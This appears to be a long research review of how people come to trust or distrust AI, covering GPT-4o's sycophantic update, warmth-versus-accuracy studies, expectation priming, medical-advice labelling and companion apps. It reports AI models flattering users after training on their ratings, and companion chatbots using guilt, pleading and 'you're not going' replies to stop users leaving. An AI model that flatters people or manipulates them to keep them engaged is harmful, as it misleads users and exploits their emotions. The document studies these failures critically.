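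During one stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But it scored well on the company's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

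This is OpenAI's own account, which it called an early assessment, and the company gave no results from testing each change separately. Still, it fits what Cheng and colleagues found. If people rate responses that agree with them as better, training a model on those ratings will make it agree more.

### Whether a model can be both warm and accurate

A single reply can be both warm and honest. For their experiment on tone, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages in the voice of a close friend that told readers they were in the wrong. It is harder to build a model that combines warmth and honesty without being told to when the user is upset or mistaken.

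Ibrahim and colleagues also tested models that were given a written instruction to be warm but no further training. On plain questions, the large Llama model's error rate fell by 4.4 percentage points while Qwen's rose by 4.1, so warmth does not always reduce accuracy. When the user was both sad and mistaken, and so most needed correcting, the error rate rose by 3.7 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen.

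GPT-4o had some of the smallest losses in accuracy after warmth training, which might mean that more capable models can change their tone with less damage. One model is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained it using a different method from the others.

The researchers suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They did not test either approach, and they call it an open question whether either would keep models both warm and accurate.

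After the failed update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launching models and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Sycophancy remained a wider problem after the update was withdrawn. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. As The Decoder notes, even the least sycophantic model endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

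These percentages are not estimates for the assistants people use now, which may do better or worse. The five models Ibrahim and colleagues trained date from 2024, and neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested any released in 2026. Both teams have published their data, so a developer could repeat the tests on a current model before releasing a friendlier version.

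## The same chatbot introduced in different ways

In the experiments on warmth, researchers changed the chatbot and recorded how users responded. To study expectations, they can instead give everyone the same chatbot and vary what they tell people about it beforehand. Any difference in trust must then come from people's expectations, either directly or through their effect on the conversation.

### Caring, manipulative or neither

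An early experiment of this kind was inspired by the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill helps patients who believe in it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Each person first read one of three introductions. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, one group read that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program with no motives, another that it had learned empathy in training, and the third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service.

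For 160 of the participants, the chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Told "no motives" | Told "caring" | Told "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 5.13 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 5.24 | 3.88 |
| Effective at giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 4.52 | 3.58 |
| Generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.96 | 4.50 |

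The three groups differed significantly on every rating except general helpfulness (p = .13). The caring introduction described only the chatbot's motives, yet it also raised ratings of its advice by almost a point. That fits the idea that people expect good answers from a chatbot they believe has good intentions. The warning lowered trustworthiness ratings by about 0.8 points compared with the neutral introduction but hardly changed ratings of the advice. People may have thought that a chatbot with something to sell could still give passable advice.

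Many people who were warned that the chatbot was manipulative didn't believe it. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who were told the chatbot was caring agreed afterwards, and 79% of the neutral group accepted that it had no motives. For the warned group, MIT News gives 44%, while Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) gives 24%. The study's published averages support the lower figure, because they fit only if about 33 of the 310 participants called the chatbot manipulative, and 44% of the roughly 100 people warned would be about 44. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that a warning prompts people to form their own opinion. Participants may also have doubted that a university would give them a malicious chatbot.

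The other 150 participants used a version of ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s. The introduction made no detectable difference, and all three groups rated its trustworthiness at about 2 out of 7. According to Scientific American, this shows that a more complex AI better reflects its user's beliefs. A simpler explanation is that ELIZA was too poor for any introduction to improve its ratings, which were already too low to fall much further. Participants strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. An introduction probably matters most when the replies are good enough for people to interpret them in more than one way.

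### Whether the conversations drifted

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also used two programs to score the tone of every message from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). When GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative as the conversation went on. The change was small, at most about 0.1 over a typical conversation of 50 messages.

Among users who thought the chatbot was caring, its messages became very slightly more positive, though the trend was significant in the scores from only one of the two programs. Pat Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring become more positive towards it, which then makes the AI more positive. But the scores don't show these users' own messages becoming more positive, though the users may have been friendlier from the start.

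Axios describes the drift as a result of what people had been told. But the published trends group people by what they concluded after the conversation, so the conversation could have shaped the conclusion. Someone whose conversation went badly might have decided at the end that the chatbot was manipulative. The downward trend also appears to come from only 16 people, so a few bad conversations could have produced it.

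### A stranger labelled human or AI

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, prevented any such drift by fixing the replies in advance. In two randomised studies, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with a stranger of the same gender. They thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the stranger's answers beforehand, either from real students or from six student characters invented by Google's PaLM 2 model.

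In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. Some answered small-talk questions and others more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. Afterwards they rated closeness on a nine-step version of the overlapping circles. After the personal questions, people felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85). After small talk, the real students scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but this difference was not significant.

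The AI's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who used more of these words. An invented character risks nothing by confiding in a stranger, but the real students wrote their answers in a laboratory, believing someone in the same room would read them, which may have made them guarded. The comparison used only six AI characters and six people, so it can't show that AI is generally better at making friends.

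The second study used only the personal questions and told some participants that their partner was an AI. That label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a person or the AI had written the answers. People who believed their partner was an AI also wrote less, an average of 182 words in total instead of 198. Closeness still rose by about one point during the AI-labelled conversations, compared with 1.2 points during the others.

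The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the direct test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = .155). The averages suggest this pattern, since AI and human answers both scored about 3.7 when labelled as AI.

Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust through a game with real money. They dropped the measure because nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. The results therefore concern closeness and effort, and nobody had to act on a partner's advice.

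### How an expectation could confirm itself

A real chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so expectations can create a feedback loop. The user's expectation changes what they write, which changes the reply, and the reply then seems to confirm the expectation.

Suppose Anna and Ben, the two tenants, each have a landlord who won't return a deposit. Anna expects the assistant to help, so she explains that the landlord blames her for a stain and that she has photographs from the day she moved in. The assistant suggests sending the photographs with a dated letter. Anna feels that it understands her situation, and she tells it more next time.

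Ben expects nothing useful from the assistant, so he types only "landlord kept deposit". Because the message has so little detail, the assistant returns a general list that ends with advice to see a lawyer. Ben decides that AI produces only filler. When he complains, the assistant apologizes, and the apology seems to him like more filler.

Both have now helped produce evidence for what they already believed. Anna's higher trust is partly deserved, because the assistant has been more useful to her. But a reply can fit her situation closely and still be wrong about the law, and she may mistake the close fit for a sign that the assistant knows the law well.

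The best-supported step is that people's expectations affect how they write, because Kleinert and colleagues assigned the labels at random. Zhang and Yu (2025) found a similar pattern in customer-service records in *Mind the Gap*, using a language model to score messages that customers had sent to human agents and to chatbots. Messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than those to chatbots. The customers were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

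However, Zhang and Yu found no detectable difference in how informative or clear the messages were. This is evidence against Ben's half of the loop, which requires doubtful users to leave out useful facts, not just to be less polite.

It is less certain whether a doubtful user's style leads to worse replies. Zhang and Yu took messages meant for chatbots and had a model rewrite the blunter ones in the style people use with human agents. After the rewriting, a second model, trained on conversations between people, was 1.9% less accurate at recognising what the customers wanted. Politeness didn't help in this test, although the rewriting may have lost some of the meaning. The test also involved only sorting requests into categories, which is a much simpler task than giving advice.

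The evidence is weakest for the step in which the chatbot's replies confirm people's beliefs. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked about the chatbot's motives only once, at the end, so we can't tell from their study whether the replies strengthened people's beliefs or left them unchanged. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, their co-author Ed Finn says that "mistrust breeds deeper mistrust" in a conversation. But most people who received the warning ended up rejecting it, so the suspicious version of the loop often doesn't develop.

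Expectations can also affect people without any loop. Kleinert and colleagues used fixed replies, and the AI label still reduced closeness. To find out how much the loop adds, researchers could give some suspicious users the replies that a chatbot had written for hopeful ones. If those users were just as distrustful as suspicious users who got their own replies, the loop would matter little.

### What people think machines can do

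In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses the term "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how an intelligent system works, what it can do and how it will behave. The name echoes "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel. A newer version, Theory of Machine 2.0, adds that users compare AI systems with each other as well as with humans. Someone may trust one chatbot to write a letter and another to search for facts, a difference that a survey about "AI" in general would miss.

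These beliefs can affect what people do even when they are technically wrong. In-Mind describes an experiment in which people estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation, but less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a video could change such beliefs. They assigned 470 US adults without expertise in AI to watch no video or one of three, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who watched the companion video rated the models slightly higher on mental capacities such as having intentions (2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 in the other groups). But this didn't make them trust the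 models' output more, and their trust was lower than that of people who watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

In a second study, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the videos had no detectable effect on this overall rate. But when Theta contradicted itself within a reply, people who had seen the machine video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

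Half of those contradictory replies still gave the right answer, so doubting them didn't always help. But a contradiction is at least a reason to doubt one particular reply, whereas a warning about motives casts doubt on all of them. Pattie Maes, who worked on the mental health study, told Axios that developers should present AI systems as not completely accurate. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that explaining how a model produces text may help users more than telling them to be careful, although the effect was small and they measured it right after the video.

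Using the assistant also weakened some of what the videos had taught. People who had seen the companion video rated language models lower on abilities such as reasoning and remembering if they had already worked with Theta than if they had not (5.41 against 5.83).

### Measuring attitudes before the conversation

People already have attitudes toward AI before they take part in an experiment, and researchers measure these with questionnaires. Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked participants to rate eight statements about AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements ranged from "There are many beneficial applications of AI" to "You would trust your life savings to an AI system". Someone could fully agree with the first and reject the second, so an average of all eight combines optimism about AI with willingness to depend on it.

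Scales for propensity to trust are narrower and measure how readily a person tends to trust a machine they know nothing about. Two people may both think AI will benefit society, but one trusts a new system from the start while the other waits for proof.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, asks more specifically about AI assistants. Before the conversation, participants rated whether such assistants generally give competent advice, have users' best interests in mind and are honest about their aims. They also said whether they would act on an assistant's advice without double-checking it. These questions measure competence trust, alignment trust and intended reliance separately.

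The timing of the score matters as much as the wording. A score taken before the conversation can't be a result of it, unlike the trust scores in *The Decision to Verify*. But it can't prove that the attitude caused what followed, because people who like AI also tend to differ from others in experience, age and other ways.

How a chatbot is introduced may matter about as much as people's prior attitudes to AI. *An Agent by Any Other Name* (Nadella, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, measured those attitudes and then described a wellness chatbot as either a named character or a plain "Wellness-Bot". Describing it as a character improved people's experience about as much as a positive initial attitude did. This finding concerns how much people enjoyed the chatbot, not whether they judged its advice well.

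### Why users differ

A questionnaire can show that Ben distrusts AI, but not why. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) adapts a theory by the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied children within the widening circles of family, school and society. The framework places the user and the chatbot together at the centre, surrounded by the setting where the person uses it, links with work and home, company decisions such as prices and updates, and the wider culture. A final layer covers how the relationship changes over time.

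Fabes and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gently questions two users' plans. One is a young researcher who is comfortable with AI and has had 800 interactions with the chatbot. She takes the pushback as a useful check and trusts the chatbot more. The other is an older, lonely person who uses a companion chatbot and has read alarming news about AI. That person feels rejected and trusts it less. The example shows how the same reply could have opposite effects, but the two users differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

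The framework mainly adds memory to the feedback loop. In the laboratory, the loop ends with the session, but many current chatbots store information about their users and adapt to them. Users also adapt, by learning which phrasings work and settling into routines. Fabes and colleagues write that by the 500th interaction, a person is responding to a chatbot that their own earlier behaviour helped shape. Two people who started with the same product may therefore have good reason to trust it to different degrees.

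Fabes and colleagues call their framework descriptive rather than causal. It doesn't estimate how much each layer matters or predict when the loop will grow stronger or fade. It also barely covers people who stop using the assistant. Anna may reach her 500th conversation and have many chances to catch the assistant in a mistake, while Ben may stop after his second and keep his low opinion because he never sees a better reply that could change it.

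## Medical advice judged by whether people think AI wrote it

Ignoring good medical advice can do as much harm as following bad advice, and people may do either when the advice comes from AI. They rate advice lower when researchers tell them that AI helped write it, but when nobody tells them the source, they rate inaccurate AI answers about as highly as answers from doctors.

### Aversion and appreciation

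The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five studies, 361 people used application data to predict how well students had done in a business degree. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's predictions and how far off each one was. Others saw their own results, both sets of results, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own.

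People who had watched the model perform were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat them. Their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among people who had seen no results. Seeing their own larger errors did not detectably lower their confidence in themselves. The model's predictions would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for participants' own predictions, so anyone who rejected the model gave up about 22% of the bonus they could have expected.

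Participants who had not seen the model's results chose it more often than they chose themselves. The trigger was seeing it make mistakes, though later papers often cite the study as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point this out and report the opposite preference. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

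weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward advice from "an algorithm", compared with 30% for the same advice from "other people". For someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163, a 45% shift means a new guess of 152. Logg and colleagues found similar gaps when people predicted which songs would be popular and who would find whom attractive. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to rely less on the algorithm than on other people.

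The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. People often prefer an algorithm to strangers' guesses until they see it fail, and then abandon it. Many have no fixed view. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about evenly between a human and an algorithm, and that a significant number moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it. But in medicine the alternative is usually a doctor or nurse, whose training is a good reason for patients to prefer them.

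### Identical advice under three labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) kept the advice the same and changed only its supposed author. They ran one study with 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and another with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read four short exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. A third were told that a doctor had written the replies, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor had worked with AI. The last label was closest to the truth, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had edited and checked them.

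In the first study, people who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable than people who saw the doctor label, by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small effect: a randomly chosen person from the doctor-label group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI-label group about 58% of the time. The gap in empathy ratings was about the same size. Reis and colleagues found no difference in how easy people found the advice to understand, so participants did not rate the AI-labeled advice lower on everything.

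In the second study, people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved (a gap of at least 0.31 standard deviations). The researchers recorded only one behaviour, whether participants saved a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the advice. About 19% did so in both the doctor and the AI group, and 23% in the joint group, but these rates were not reliably different. Saving a link may show only curiosity, and participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. The evidence for under-trust here therefore comes from people's stated views and doesn't show how they act when they are ill.

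Whether the lower ratings were a mistake is also debatable. A doctor had checked all four replies, so these replies did not deserve lower ratings. But readers who cannot judge medical advice have to go by its source, and a medical licence is useful evidence. The ratings for the joint label are harder to defend, because people rated that advice no more reliable than the chatbot's alone, even though a doctor's review should have reassured them.

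Later experiments found similar effects. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They did not find the AI nurse more credible than ChatGPT, despite its medical training. They also rated both AI sources lower than the human nurse on competence and benevolence, so the AI label seems to reduce both competence trust and alignment trust.

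Whether the advice matched common expectations affected its credibility as much as who gave it. Some participants read accurate but counterintuitive advice, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the details made a heart attack unlikely. Counterintuitive advice scored 0.34 points lower for credibility than advice that matched expectations, whoever gave it, and 0.48 points lower in the chest pain case. Caution is sensible there, since a missed heart attack can be fatal and an unnecessary hospital trip only takes up an evening. Doubting accurate advice offers no such protection in the other scenario, which was about diet and cholesterol.

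People who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but this did not hold for ChatGPT. An AI label might lead these sceptics to trust advice too much.

The penalty extends to doctors who use AI, which gives them a reason not to disclose it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if the description mentioned AI, even for administrative work. Their average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 when the doctor used AI for administration, and to 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment.

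### Inaccurate answers that people did not spot

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reversed the approach of Reis and colleagues by hiding the source and varying the answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. They used four doctors' ratings to sort GPT-3's answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions, each with one answer, without knowing who had written it. The table shows their average judgements, on scales from 1 to 5 except in the first row.

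| Judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People found the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers. The two sets of answers did not differ reliably on the other four measures. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, people accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, which is chance level, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

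One question was whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer, that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed", sounds careful to someone without medical training.

However, answers in the low-accuracy group were not necessarily wrong. One "yes" and three "maybes" from the four doctors were enough to put an answer there. The doctors also knew that AI had written the answers, which may have influenced their ratings. Three of them later rated the HealthTap doctors' answers too, and scored the AI's answers as significantly less accurate. Six other doctors, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Some of the apparent over-trust may therefore come from experts giving answers lower ratings because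 they knew AI wrote them.

The comparison also favored GPT-3 because some of the doctors' answers were hurried. One about taping fingers has "gt" for "get" and misspells "circulation". This difference in writing quality may have affected people's ratings.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians likewise could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, but gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. Some may instead have assumed that an expert wrote the advice they thought was better.

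### How both results can hold

People's ratings of medical advice can depend on both the text and the label saying who wrote it. Readers who cannot tell whether advice is sound may judge it by its clarity, which favours AI answers even when they are wrong. If these readers then learn that AI wrote an answer, they may rate it lower whether or not it is sound.

In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues tested text and label together by showing 100 people answers with randomly chosen labels. The labels had little effect overall. But people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labeled "Doctor" than when they were labeled "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI", while the labels made no detectable difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones. If that pattern is real, an AI label reduces trust mainly in accurate answers. The evidence is weak, because finding an effect for one set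 of answers and not the other does not show that the two effects differ.

The idea that clear writing hides errors is also unproven. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference between the doctors' and the AI's answers in length, tone or a standard readability score. Researchers could test the idea directly by rewriting the doctors' answers to be as clear as the AI's and seeing whether their ratings rise.

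### When people have to describe the symptoms themselves

Getting an answer from an AI is harder than reading a finished one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants talked to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

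The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. In conversations with participants, this fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. These participants' final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, worse than the group without a chatbot. The models alone were right about where to seek care 56.3% of the time, while participants who used them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

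The first loss happened partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

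The second loss happened when people chose among the suggestions. In roughly half or more of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer left it out. Distrust may not be the cause of this apparent underreliance. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

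Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any one condition in it matched, so participants would have scored about twice as well if they had copied down every suggestion. But a patient who did this at home would have a list that was two-thirds wrong.

Users therefore need to judge how well they and the model perform together. Someone who hears that a chatbot passes medical exams may be right about its knowledge but still expect too much from a conversation in which she forgets to mention a symptom. Distrust can also lower the pair's performance. One participant seemed to withhold information to test the model's suggestions, much as Ben, who doubted his assistant, told it too little.

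Developers who test a model on simulated patients can also overestimate how well real people will do with its help. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with real users, especially if they prompt users for missing symptoms. More medical knowledge alone might help little, since the models already did well on these conditions when given the full description.

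### Opinions that go out of date

Opinions of chatbots can go out of date because chatbots change, whereas the statistical model that Dietvorst and colleagues used stayed the same throughout their experiment. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Most tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

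Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Medical advice is harder to check, so AI may have improved at it more slowly.

A fixed opinion of AI can become wrong as models improve. Suppose Ben finds the right answer to 60 of 100 questions by searching the web. He tries a free chatbot that gets 50 right with the questions he types, and sensibly stops using it. A year later, a better model would get 90 right with the same questions, so if Ben kept searching the web instead, he would get 30 fewer right. Research can create the same problem. Shekar and colleagues tested answers written by GPT-3, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

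Experiments suggest that people's opinions of an AI system would lag behind changes in its accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. As participants saw its results, they revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified. They also carried beliefs between tasks. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although the assistant's accuracy differed from task to task. A person who has seen a chatbot fail at arithmetic may therefore doubt its medical advice too.

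But people do learn from results if they keep using a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its reliability. They did not adjust to human advisers in the same way, which fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people react more strongly to a machine's errors. Participants also relied heavily on the model from the start (83% in the first trial of one experiment), so low expectations were not the usual problem.

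Outdated opinions can also be too favourable. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) present a mathematical model of workers who divide limited effort among projects. Workers who underestimate the AI put too much effort into each project, so they still benefit as it improves, but more slowly. Workers who overestimate it put too little into each, and their total output can fall even as the AI gets better.

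None of this research directly measures under-trust caused by an outdated opinion. Biswas and colleagues kept the assistant's accuracy fixed within each task, and Qi and Wang used a mathematical model of workers, not real people. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) classifies Reddit posts about new models, partly by whether users describe a gap between what they expected and what the model could do, but people who have given up on chatbots are unlikely to post there. The idea that many people now underrate AI because they remember an older or free version is an inference from how slowly people learn and how fast AI changes. A direct test would ask people which model they last used and how accurate they think chatbots are, then measure how well they do with a current one.

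## Companion apps that profit from attachment

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support through a character that users return to. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, paid extras and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people use the app for longer. The companies therefore make money from users' closeness to the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot or the company deserves their trust.

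### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. A farewell gives the company a last chance to keep the user in the app.

To see how commercial apps use that chance, the researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative. (The paper's summary mentions 1,200 "real farewells", but only the replies came from real products.)

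They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

The table shows how common each tactic was among the manipulative replies and how people responded to it in two later experiments. Some replies used more than one tactic.

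| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time in the chat afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
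| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The times come from an experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye. After Jessie's reply, they could leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The hint worked best, keeping people about 80 seconds longer and drawing an average of 3.6 further messages, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, comes from this comparison of messages,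 but the starting point was close to zero.

De Freitas and colleagues' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after the pushier replies, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of these, the user repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, users replied politely, including one who reassured a chatbot that said it feared being left alone.

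The manipulative replies may have kept people chatting partly because they gave people something to answer, while the neutral goodbye closed the conversation. A harmless question such as "What are you doing tonight?" might have kept people just as long, but the researchers didn't test one.

The hint's effect doesn't seem to depend on closeness either. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but neither is long enough to form a deep bond. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Pleading might work much better on them than it did on people who had just met Jessie.

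The last column of the table shows results from 1,137 people who imagined using an invented company's app and read its reply to a goodbye. The neutral reply in this case was "Okay. That's all for now". Pleading and pretending to hold the user back made people much more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. Some participants in the Jessie experiment had already complained on Reddit, where one called the chatbot "suddenly possessive and clingy".

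The hint had no detectable effect on any of these reactions, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seemed to do the company no harm, and a company that watched only usage and complaints would have good reason to keep using it.

None of these experiments measured whether people believed what the chatbot told them. They show that a companion can change what people do without first gaining their trust.

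### Deliberate design or by-product

The replies alone can't show whether anyone at these companies planned them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. They take the lack of manipulation in Flourish's replies as a sign that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour, which is plausible, but one app is weak evidence. An app's source of income doesn't closely predict how often it manipulates users. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but among the five apps that used manipulation, two of them had the highest rates and the third had the lowest.

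Some of the replies may reflect how the characters were written. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.AI advertises that users create its characters. A character written as a jealous lover might grab someone's arm because that fits the role.

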